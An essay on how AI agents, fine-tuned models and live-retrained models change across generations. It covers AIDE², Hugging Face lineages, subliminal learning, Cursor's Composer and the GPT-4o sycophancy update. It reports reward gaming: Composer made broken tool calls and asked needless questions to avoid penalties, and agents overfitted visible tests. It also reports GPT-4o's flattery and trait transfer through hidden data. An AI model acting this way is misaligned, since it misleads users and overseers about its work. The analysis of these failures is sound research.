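*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which breeds agents for AI research. Each agent gets a program and a fixed budget and tries to improve the program. AIDE² grades the agent on hidden data across three kinds of task: training models, solving hard optimisation puzzles and improving other agents' scaffolds. The best agent so far is always the parent of the next. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the changes to each new agent, while the agents under test ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

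In eight days, AIDE² produced 99 altered agents, and seven of them became the new best. The top score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², had spent two years developing an agent by hand, and that agent scored 0.749. Two more runs accepted only two and four changes, so the main run may have been lucky.

The highest of many noisy grades tends to overstate an agent's performance, so the test on tasks outside the search is more important. On programming-contest problems, the starting agent averaged 1,536 rating points, the hand-built agent 1,511 and the final agent 1,790. The final agent also beat the starting agent on three other benchmarks, and on all four it did at least as well as the hand-built one. The fifth of the seven accepted agents already showed most of this improvement, and the last two changes brought a clear further gain only on the contest problems.

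The improved scaffold was useful with other models too. On the contest problems, Gemini 3 Flash with the final scaffold and a larger budget averaged 1,858 points, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 with the starting scaffold averaged 1,796. On model-training tasks, Fable 5 did about equally well with either scaffold.

### Generations per day

The Darwin Gödel Machine made about six new agents a day, but the lineage leading to its best agent advanced only one generation every 2.3 days. AIDE² tested about twelve agents a day, and the lineage leading to its best agent advanced seven generations in eight days. The bacteria in Lenski's experiment go through seven to fifteen times as many generations a day as these lineages did.

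The number of instances was far higher. The Darwin Gödel Machine's roughly 41 working children each tried at least 60 tasks, for a total of nearly 2,500 attempts for a line of six generations. These attempts served only as trials, like the chats of the online shop that breeds its prompts.

Short lines of descent seem to be normal. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs, each of 100 iterations, from four systems, including GEPA and OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The median number of steps from the first program to the best was six for mathematical problems and four for contest programming. Most of each run went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program.

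Running more computers in parallel adds siblings more easily than generations, because a child must finish its tests before it can become a parent. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to test a single program. Unless such a test can be split among many machines, each generation takes about four days.

### Why so few steps are enough

A blind process would need far more generations to achieve the same result. AIDE²'s seven accepted changes each raised the grade by about 1.5% on average. If agents left copies in proportion to their grades, an agent with a 1.5% advantage would need about 640 generations to spread through a population of 100, by the formula for spread times. Seven such changes in succession would take about 4,450 generations, or nearly fourteen years at AIDE²'s pace.

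AIDE² took eight days because it makes an agent the only parent as soon as that agent has the highest grade, rather than copying agents in proportion to their grades. An agent with any lead, even 1.5%, therefore produces all the offspring. The selection rule causes this part of the gap, which would exist even if the changes were random.

The improvements in the Darwin Gödel Machine were larger. Raising the score from 20% to 50% in six steps takes an average relative gain of about 16% per step. If agents reproduced in proportion to their scores, each such change would still need about 50 generations to spread through a population of 42, or about 300 for all six. The actual selection rule favours good agents much more strongly. The experimenters also needed only one excellent agent, not an archive full of its descendants.

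The changes are also aimed. A model reads the results of earlier agents and proposes a change that might fix a particular weakness, which greatly shortens the wait for a useful one. A random edit to an agent's code would usually break it. If one random edit in 10,000 helped, AIDE² would have waited more than two years for each improvement at twelve tests a day. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of answers from its language models, and it does better with better models. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of answers from small language models, and larger models didn't improve its results.

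Even changes intended as improvements often fail. AIDE² rejected 92 of its 99 proposals, and nearly half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents could no longer edit code. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, about 30% of the lines that models added to programs were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same run. The models most often adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to improve its score.

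Inheritance explains only part of the progress. According to Pelleriti and colleagues, these systems sometimes clearly outperform independent sampling, in which a model writes many separate programs and keeps the best one, but the advantage depends heavily on the task, the starting program and the model. They also cite a study by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple methods matched elaborate evolutionary ones. When independent sampling does as well, the improvement comes from many attempts by a capable model, and inheritance adds little.

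### Dependence on the score

Agrawal and colleagues showed that the same search can make a model perform worse when the score is reversed. They used GEPA to find prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics while still describing the task correctly. The winning prompt added irrelevant facts to the instructions, such as that honey never spoils. The model's success rate fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in.

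Even a score chosen with good intentions can reward the wrong thing. Pelleriti and colleagues retested the best programs from contest-programming runs on hidden cases. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that their programs had adapted to the visible tests without getting better at the real task. On one problem, a program lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests even though its visible score had risen. More search doesn't solve this, and in the model from *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, it only brings agents to the wrong target sooner.

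AIDE² reduces this risk by grading agents on data they cannot see. About a quarter of the agents it tested and rejected had scored higher than their parent on the visible data. Srikanth and colleagues also looked for cheating on a kind of task outside the search, in which agents wrote small programs for graphics chips. They counted cases in which a program seemed fast in an isolated test but lost most of its advantage, or crashed, in real use. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, although AIDE² had never selected for honesty.

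One of the final agent's changes repaired a scoring script that failed on every test case whenever a single case failed. The repair was legitimate, but it could have raised the agent's grade without making it better at research. Another inherited change, a rule for ignoring lucky scores, never affected a decision when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it. It spread by hitchhiking, because AIDE² copies the whole agent, including its useless parts.

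Designing a good score can take much longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. A count of generations per day does not include this work.

### Collapse onto one line

Strong selection quickly removes variety. When GEPA always chose the best prompt as the parent, it found one good strategy, then used the rest of its budget on failed attempts to improve it. When writing programs, the starting agent in AIDE² likewise always built on its best one, so nearly all its later programs descended from one early draft. The final agent instead maintains several strategies and regularly applies a different one to the best program.

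AIDE² allows only one parent at a time, so its effective population size is one, even though it tested 99 new agents. If a lucky grade makes a poor agent the new best, every later agent in the run descends from it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive protects against this, but it requires testing many agents that lead to no improvement.

### After the search ends

For natural selection to continue after a search, people would have to use the evolved agents, copy them and breed from the copies. Zhang and colleagues did not deploy their agents, but they published the system's code, so others can start new runs. Srikanth and colleagues warn that their evolved agents are complex and hard to understand, which makes them difficult to fit into a product.

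The researchers did use one evolved agent as a parent again, starting six new searches of 50 steps each from the fifth accepted agent in the main run. That agent also wrote the changes in three of the searches, and the hand-built agent wrote them in the other three. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, so the evolved agent was about as good at writing changes as the hand-built one, though three runs each are too few to detect a small difference. This was a second round of breeding in the laboratory, and the choice of parent didn't depend on success among users.

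Google has deployed programs that AlphaEvolve produced. According to Google Cloud, one of them schedules work in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Another made an important part of Gemini's code 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, its output helps train the models that later versions of AlphaEvolve may use. But the faster code shortens training without passing any of its traits to the new model, and Google chose it for its speed, not for how well the resulting model produced further programs.

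## Fine-tuned models and their descendants

When someone trains a new model from an existing model's weights, the new model inherits the existing model's traits. Hundreds of thousands of models on Hugging Face, a website where people publish models for others to download, were made this way, and their pages list the parent model. Prompts and skills have no comparable record of descent.

### How weights pass from parent to child

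Fine-tuning starts with a copy of a parent model's weights, whereas training from scratch starts with random ones. The training program uses a set of examples, each with an input and a desired output, and repeatedly changes the weights slightly to make the desired outputs more probable. The parent's file doesn't change, so one model can have thousands of children.

After fine-tuning, a model's weights remain close to those it copied from its parent. Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, trained ten image-recognition models from scratch and fine-tuned each in 24 ways. A model's weights are a long list of numbers, so the distance between two models can be calculated as if they were points in space. The fine-tuned models were on average 325 from their own parent, while the parents were 2,753 apart. All ten parents had the same design and were trained on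 the same images, so the fine-tuned models' closeness to their own parent came mainly from the copied weights. In their weights, fine-tuned models clearly meet Lewontin's condition that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights, not just its architecture or code. This is much stricter than Hendrycks's criterion for retention, which a model can meet by reusing a design or dataset.

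Changing billions of weights is expensive, so many people train an adapter instead. The parent's weights stay fixed, and training affects only a small add-on. In the common method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), each large table of weights, or matrix, becomes

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is the parent's matrix and BA is the product of two much smaller matrices. The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the strength of the correction. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B and A together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The adapter is a small file that does nothing without its parent, and removing it restores the parent exactly.

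Merging gives a child several parents, usually by averaging their weights. Suppose two people fine-tune the same base model, and their training adds D₁ and D₂ to its weights W₀. The average of the two models is W₀ + D₁/2 + D₂/2. The child keeps everything the parents had in common but only half of what either of them learned. A gene, by contrast, passes to a child whole or not at all, so a useful gene keeps its full strength through any number of matings. Halving the change in weights doesn't necessarily halve the change in behaviour, and the results are hard to predict. When Falk and colleagues averaged models, accuracy sometimes rose if the models differed only in the random seed of their fine-tuning, but nearly always fell if they differed in another setting, such as the learning rate.

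Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, counted the different types of descendant on Hugging Face in February 2026.

| Type of descendant | What happens to the parent's weights | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | They stay fixed, and a small add-on corrects them | 270,177 |
| Fine-tuned model | Further training changes them | 243,502 |
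| Quantised model | Rounding makes the file smaller and the model cheaper to run | 124,908 |
| Merged model | They combine with the weights of other parents | 14,455 |

The network also contained 61,386 base models. About 1.8 million of the 2.56 million models on Hugging Face had no usable record of descent. By late October 2026, the site's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models, so the count for every type is probably higher now.

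### The Hugging Face family trees

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied inheritance among 1.86 million models, nearly all the models on Hugging Face at the time. People who upload a fine-tuned model can add a tag naming its parent, and Laufer and colleagues used these tags to build family trees.

One of the trees starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. It had 18 children, five fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own, and one had many more than the other. The whole tree had 147 models in five generations. Some other trees were almost 40 generations deep, but most were shallow, with many models descending directly from one popular parent.

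Laufer and colleagues then tested whether relatives are alike, using only fine-tuning links so that every model had a single parent. They compared the metadata on each model's page, such as its licence, languages and task, without running the models or comparing their weights. They counted the words in each page's metadata, giving rare words more weight, and scored the similarity of two pages from 0, for no words in common, to 1, for the same words in the same weighted proportions. Two other measures showed the same general pattern, as did a comparison of the model cards, the longer descriptions that accompany about two-thirds of the models.

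Models in the same family were much more alike than models chosen at random. Siblings were more alike than a parent and its child. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, because a child differs from its parent by one set of errors and from its sibling by two. Laufer and colleagues conclude that siblings tend to change in the same direction.

They found several such trends:

- **Licences.** A child had a different licence from its parent in 15% of cases, and the change was usually from a restrictive licence to a permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derived model to pass on the licence terms too, yet it most often gave way to licences without that rule.
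- **Languages.** Base models tend to list many languages and their descendants only a few, most often English alone.
- **Model cards.** A child's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of descendants had a card with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

Laufer and colleagues call these one-way changes "drifts", although in population genetics drift means random change. They suggest that pressures from the market or developers' habits cause the changes. But most of the change occurs between a parent and its own children, so it belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. It would happen even if every model had the same number of children, and is therefore not evidence of selection.

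Some of the resemblance between siblings may not be inherited either. Two siblings can share a tag that names their parent, which the parent itself doesn't have. Their model cards may also be similar because their makers used the same training software, which fills in a template. That would be like the resemblance between instruction files that Claude Code's /init command writes for different projects.

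Most importantly, the traits in this study are descriptions of models rather than measures of their behaviour. A model whose page lists only English may still answer in French as well as its parent does, and a new licence does not change how a model behaves towards users.

### Finding unrecorded parents

Uploaders choose whether to name a model's parent, and nobody checks whether they are right. Several research groups have therefore tried to work out which models descend from which by examining the models themselves.

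One method, MoTHer, uses only the weights, treating models with similar weights as relatives and inferring which came first from the weights' statistical distribution. Falk and colleagues tried it on their image models and scored the links it found on a scale where 1 means finding every true link and no false ones. It scored 0.82 on successive saved stages of the same training runs. When the children of one parent differed in random seed, learning rate or final layer, it scored between 0.08 and 0.09, and when they differed in training algorithm, it scored zero. In real collections, siblings usually differ in at least one of these ways.

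*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which uses both weights and behaviour to test one suspected parent and child at a time. It subtracts the child's weights from the parent's to build a third model that represents what fine-tuning changed. If the two models are parent and child, the responses of the child and the third model together should account for the parent's responses.

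*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers lineage without using the models' weights. The method measures the probability each model assigns to the correct answers to examples from several tasks. Fine-tuning on a task raises these probabilities, and a child should keep its parent's increases and add one for the new task. So if one model does better than another on exactly one task and about equally well on the rest, the second is probably its parent. The method combines these comparisons to choose the most plausible tree.

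In tests on 25 small trees, the method identified 74% of the parents correctly when it could use the original training examples. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models. The test conditions were favourable, since Ogawa and colleagues knew the base model and all the possible tasks, and no model was missing from the tree. Errors would accumulate over long lines of descent. If each link has a 74% chance of being right, independently of the others, a line of four links has a 30% chance of being entirely correct.

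### How few models supply the offspring

The recorded links are good enough to roughly estimate effective population size from the chance that two randomly chosen offspring have the same parent.

Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 fine-tuned models with a recorded parent. These form about 18.3 billion possible pairs, and in 119.8 million of them both models have the same parent. Two models picked at random therefore have about a one in 152 chance of sharing a parent, which gives an effective population size of about 152. Laufer and colleagues also counted 193 billion sets of three siblings. The counts of sibling pairs and triples together imply that the largest group of siblings had between about 4,800 and 10,500 members.

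Base models come from large companies, which gives them a head start. Excluding the models fine-tuned directly from them leaves 40,922 models, each with a parent that was itself fine-tuned. Of the 837 million pairs these models form, 11.8 million are siblings, which gives an even smaller effective size of about 71.

Both estimates depend on several assumptions:

- Every recorded model counts as one offspring, whether or not anybody uses it.
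- Models from different years count as one generation. Within a single year people probably choose among fewer parents, which would lower the estimate.
- The recorded links are representative. If unrecorded children have more varied parents, the true figure is higher.

Downloads are similarly concentrated. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that the most popular model received 9.1% of all downloads among the top 3,000 in July 2026, the top ten received 24.8% and the top 100 received 53.4%. If each download counted as one offspring, the effective population size of these 3,000 models would be at most about 83. Most of the site's other models would barely change that number. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of downloads, and that 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime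 downloads. An earlier report from Hugging Face (2026) put the share with fewer than 200 at about half. New uploads alone can't explain the difference, so the two reports probably used different methods.

With an effective population size of 152, an advantage of less than about 0.7% per generation matters little compared with luck. Wei and colleagues found that the number of children per model follows a very unequal distribution, close to a power law. In such a distribution, the highest numbers of children tend to rise as the population grows. If this continues, the effective size will grow more slowly than the number of models, so more uploads may not help selection much.

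Developers may choose the most popular parents because they are better, so the concentration need not be due to luck. The most common base models come from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports that Alibaba itself claims more than 300,000. Such counts depend heavily on how a derivative is defined.

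Quality may well have contributed to Qwen's success. But Rai also mentions that Alibaba distributes the models through its own cloud platform, and that more derivatives attract more users, who build further derivatives. A model derived from Qwen inherits its weights, but not the cloud platform or developers' habit of using Qwen. Selection needs success to pass from parent to child, and mostly that doesn't seem to happen. Of the roughly 620,000 derived models in Wei and colleagues' network, only 29,286 (about 5%) had any descendants.

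### Which behaviour a child inherits

A difference in behaviour between parent models seems to have survived fine-tuning in experiments by Falk and colleagues. Seven of their ten parents had learned to recognise images from labelled examples, and three had learned without labels. After fine-tuning on a new set of images, the children of the first group averaged 78.9% accuracy and those of the second 74.8%. This is limited evidence, because the averages leave out the children that did poorly and the second group had only three parents.

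The family trees that Ogawa and colleagues built for language models are evidence that later fine-tuning leaves intact much of what a model learned from earlier tasks. Their method depends on this, and it could not have found 74% of the parents if each round of training had erased the effects of the one before.

Fine-tuned models can also inherit weaknesses. Ogawa and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues (2025) on adversarial prompts, which are texts designed to make a model misbehave. Prompts designed against a base model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed against unrelated models did. Fine-tuners usually have no reason to remove a weakness they don't know about, so it can spread to thousands of models without giving any of them an advantage.

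Traits that fine-tuners do care about can disappear in one generation. Developers train most large models to refuse certain requests, and some users want versions that don't. In late October 2026, the makers of four of the top 30 models on Hugging Face's trending list advertised the removal of these refusals by putting words such as "uncensored" in the models' names. Two of the four had about two million downloads each. Such versions can appear quickly. One on the list, an uncensored copy of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, was last updated only about a day after the original.

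Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning language models on a narrow task made them misbehave much more broadly (cited in Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*). A model fine-tuned from a well-behaved parent may therefore misbehave, even in work unrelated to its fine-tuning data.

Some behaviours are thus more heritable than others. General ability and unnoticed weaknesses seem to persist, while refusals can vanish as soon as somebody trains against them. These experiments cover only a few generations of fine-tuned models, so they don't show how much of a base model's behaviour would survive after ten or twenty.

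### Traits hidden in training data

A model can also acquire a trait from another model without inheriting its weights. Nief and colleagues' paper is mainly about subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. In the original experiments, a "teacher" model passed a preference to a "student" model through data that had no visible connection to that preference. The teacher and student had the same base model.

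In a typical experiment, the researchers tell the teacher in its system prompt that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. Then they fine-tune the student on the remaining answers, without the prompt about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal. Sometimes the student names cats much more often than it did before fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

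The effect would matter for selection because developers often train models on text from other models. A trait could spread through this text even if everyone who inspected the text considered it harmless. The trait would then have a second route of inheritance, much as bacteria can pass a gene to a neighbour as well as to their offspring.

Nief and colleagues tested how robust this route is. They trained student models on 10,000 number sequences each, repeated most experiments with six sets of data, and asked 50 questions 100 times each. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%.

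That result required an adapter of the right size. With a rank of 2, the student mentioned wolves in only 1.0% of answers. The figure peaked at a rank of 32 and fell to 10.3% at a rank of 512. When Nief and colleagues changed all the weights instead of using an adapter, the effect disappeared. The best rank also depended on the animal. It was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and no rank worked for dolphins. Another model, Llama 3.1, showed no effect.

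The student's system prompt mattered just as much. The 50.4% result came from students given Qwen's standard prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, in both training and testing. The figure fell to 12.9% when the test had no system prompt. Students trained with a rank-8 adapter and a prompt that identified them as ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when tested with Qwen's. Nief and colleagues traced most of the effect to what the adapter does when the model processes the name in the prompt.

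Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way for traits to spread. If the online shop fine-tuned a model on such data and then wrote its own system prompt, the hidden preference would probably have little effect. But adapters are the most common type of descendant on Hugging Face, and many people use a model with its standard prompt, so the conditions for traits to spread this way may not be rare. Nief and colleagues also tested only small models. They could not check whether their explanation holds for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

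### Why most lines are short

In Laufer and colleagues' data, about 150,000 models were direct children of base models. They had about 30,000 fine-tuned children, an average of 0.2 each. Models in the second and later generations averaged about 0.27. These averages are a little too low because some recent models had not yet had time to produce offspring. But a population whose members average fewer than one child each shrinks with every generation, and new base models keep the number of fine-tuned models growing.

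79% of the fine-tuned models had no recorded grandparent, and only 6% had a great-grandparent. A few lines ran to almost 40 generations, but these could come from people who repeatedly continued training their own model.

People usually build on the original model instead of somebody else's version of it. Wei and colleagues compared each derived model that had descendants with its parent, counting the new models that people built on each in the 90 days after the derived model's release. For medium-sized models, the median result corresponds to about 26 new children of the parent for every new child of the derived model. This makes sense because a base model is better known and more general, while someone has already adapted a fine-tuned model to their own purpose.

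Base models also soon have successors. Wei and colleagues divide the history of open models at three major releases: Meta's Llama 1 in March 2023, Llama 3 thirteen months later, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 a year after that. Updates within one family can come faster. By August 2026, Alibaba had gone from Qwen 3 to Qwen 3.8. The ten largest family trees in Laufer and colleagues' study grew slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off, as one would expect if developers gradually moved to newer models.

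An adapter normally can't be transferred to a new model. If the new model's matrices have a different number of rows or columns, the old correction can't be added to them. Even if the sizes match, the adapter corrects weights that the new model doesn't have. Weights can differ a lot even between models with the same design and training images, as they did among Falk and colleagues' ten parent models.

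Developers can reuse training data when they change base models. Suppose the online shop has trained an adapter on 5,000 good conversations with customers. When it switches to a new base model, it has to discard the adapter, but it can train another on the same conversations. It can also reuse its training program and settings, although the best settings may have changed. The new adapter gets its traits from the old data but has none of the old weights. Wei and colleagues note that Hugging Face's records don't capture this kind of continuity and may not even link Qwen 3 to Qwen 2.

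Selection could continue among datasets after a lineage of model weights has ended. If many developers train new models on the datasets that worked best before, those datasets will be copied more often. But each generation requires a new round of training, and developers can edit or mix the datasets between rounds.

Old base models remain available after new ones arrive, because developers can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. According to The AI Wire, 13 of the 25 most downloaded models in the summer of 2026 dated from 2022, and none was from 2026. Many of these downloads go to small models that do simple jobs inside other software, so they are weak evidence of which models agents use. If people can use a model only through a company's servers, the company can retire it for everyone at once. Doing so can also end every fine-tuned version that depends on it, regardless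 of how well those versions work.

With so few generations, small advantages have no time to accumulate. To spread through 191,072 models in three generations, a new variant would have to multiply about 3,300 times as fast as its rivals in each generation. Few fine-tuned models come close to this, but a popular base model can have thousands of children in a single generation. When a trait becomes common among fine-tuned models, the most likely reason is that a widely used base model already had it.

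## Retraining models on the results of live use

If a developer trains a model on records of its own use, one chat can affect later ones through the weights, even though chats leave no offspring. In the earlier example, the online shop's model offered a refund for 60% of certain complaints and a replacement for 40%, however well the replacements worked. Suppose the developer now records which answers satisfied customers and trains the model further on these records. If replacements satisfied customers more often than refunds did, they become more probable, and the agent may offer 450,000 of them in the next million chats instead of 400,000.

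### Cursor's code completion

The company behind the code editor Cursor retrains models this way unusually fast. It started with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain that Cursor records which suggestions users accept and reject. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of the system, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press the key within ten seconds.

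Cursor then turns the records into rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model gets the most reward by showing only suggestions above that level. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on whether it leads to more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

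The rewards change the weights through a method called policy gradient, which uses the formula

∇J = E[R ∇ln π(a|s)]

Here J is the model's average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did, π(a|s) is the probability the model gave to a in that state, and R is the reward that followed. ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise a quantity fastest, and E is an average over many cases. Training shifts the weights to make rewarded suggestions more probable and penalised ones less probable.

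The formula holds only if the suggestions came from the model being updated. After an update, the old records come from a slightly different model, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect new records before the next step. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours, apparently the shortest interval any developer had documented by late 2026. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or at least 25 million per interval, though many requests lead to no suggestion.

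The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

### Cursor's coding agent

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, its model for coding agents. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), derives rewards from how users responded, and updates all the weights. It then runs tests on the new checkpoint, including its own benchmark, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

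Cursor measured the gains with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions. With the retrained Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

Choosing between successive checkpoints this way would be much harder. If half of all edits normally stay in the code, a standard test needs about 30,000 edits per version to detect a rise of 2.28%. If that gain took twenty checkpoints, each added an average of about 0.11%, and detecting that difference takes 400 times as much data, or about 12 million edits per version. Training can add up many small, uncertain corrections without testing each one. The checks in the five-hour cycle therefore serve mainly to catch bad updates, not to choose the best of several versions.

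Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor at first discarded records in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This stopped when Cursor began counting such calls as failures. Another part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer increasingly avoided penalties for risky edits by asking the user for clarification instead. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

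Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is harder to get away with in live use than in simulations, because people who want working code notice when they don't get it. This is plausible for broken tool calls, but less reassuring when users like the behaviour that earns the undeserved reward.

### What reaches the next model

Composer's checkpoints inherit each other's weights, but the line can end when Cursor releases a new model. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, that model starts from the same open checkpoint as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so any changes that live use had made to Composer 2's weights were probably not passed on. Composer 2.5 came out in May 2026, about two months after the description of the five-hour cycle. A line that lasts two months has time for at most about 290 such cycles.

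Records of live use can remain available for training after a model's weights are replaced. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, its first model since it acquired Cursor. Cursor said the training data included trillions of tokens from real interactions between developers and agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes training the next version on examples that Grok 4.5 had rewritten and on a wide range of agent tasks, but doesn't mention updating the weights from live use.

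Meta runs a slower loop for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes fifteen versions, eight of which came out between August 2024 and April 2025, or about one a month. Meta compared each of the eight with its predecessor for seven days, usually giving each version 10% of the traffic. Seven of the eight raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them.

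The exception was version 12, which reduced use by 2.9%. Meta trains its chat models with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer. The reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations from the public, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chat model towards answers that the reward model scored unreliably. They now treat it as a warning if the reward model scores a new version higher more than 65% of the time.

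The paper calls the fifteen versions generations, but the fine-tuning it describes starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, not from the previous chat model. In terms of weights, the versions are therefore closer to siblings than to parent and child. Each version passes on mostly data to the next, including conversations with earlier versions and people's ratings of the answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

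OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, shows what can happen when users approve of undesirable behavior. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates its models by fine-tuning a base model on good answers and then applying reinforcement learning with several reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check.

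User approval counted again when OpenAI chose which version to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

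The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH flattered users and did too much to keep conversations going. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and the A/B results were good, so it released HH anyway.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and ended the next day. Users soon complained about the flattery. One had mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. HH was thus in general use for three to five days, including the rollout and withdrawal. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

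The A/B test could not reveal the mistake in the reward because the test and the reward relied on much the same evidence. Users' short-term approval had pushed training towards flattery, and the same approval then made the flattering version look best in the test. A larger test would only have measured that preference more precisely.

Withdrawing HH did not remove sycophancy from ChatGPT. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding. Sycophancy therefore persisted by hitchhiking on these abilities. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less inclined to validate whatever users said.

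OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes. But return visits remained important. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo with the goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

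### Selection or learning

Each Composer checkpoint has a single successor, like the notes in an agent's progress file, so all of the change is in the transmission term of the Price equation. Composer's broken tool calls became common through learning with Lamarckian inheritance. Training changed the weights, and every later checkpoint inherited the change without any variant displacing another.

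Reinforcement learning can reasonably be compared to natural selection when a model answers the same question repeatedly. The possible answers are the variants, their probabilities are the frequencies, and answers with above-average rewards become more common, much as fitter organisms do. But an update also changes the model's answers to questions that nobody has asked yet, which copying successful answers would not do. Even if reinforcement learning counts as selection, a generation is one update of the weights, not one chat.

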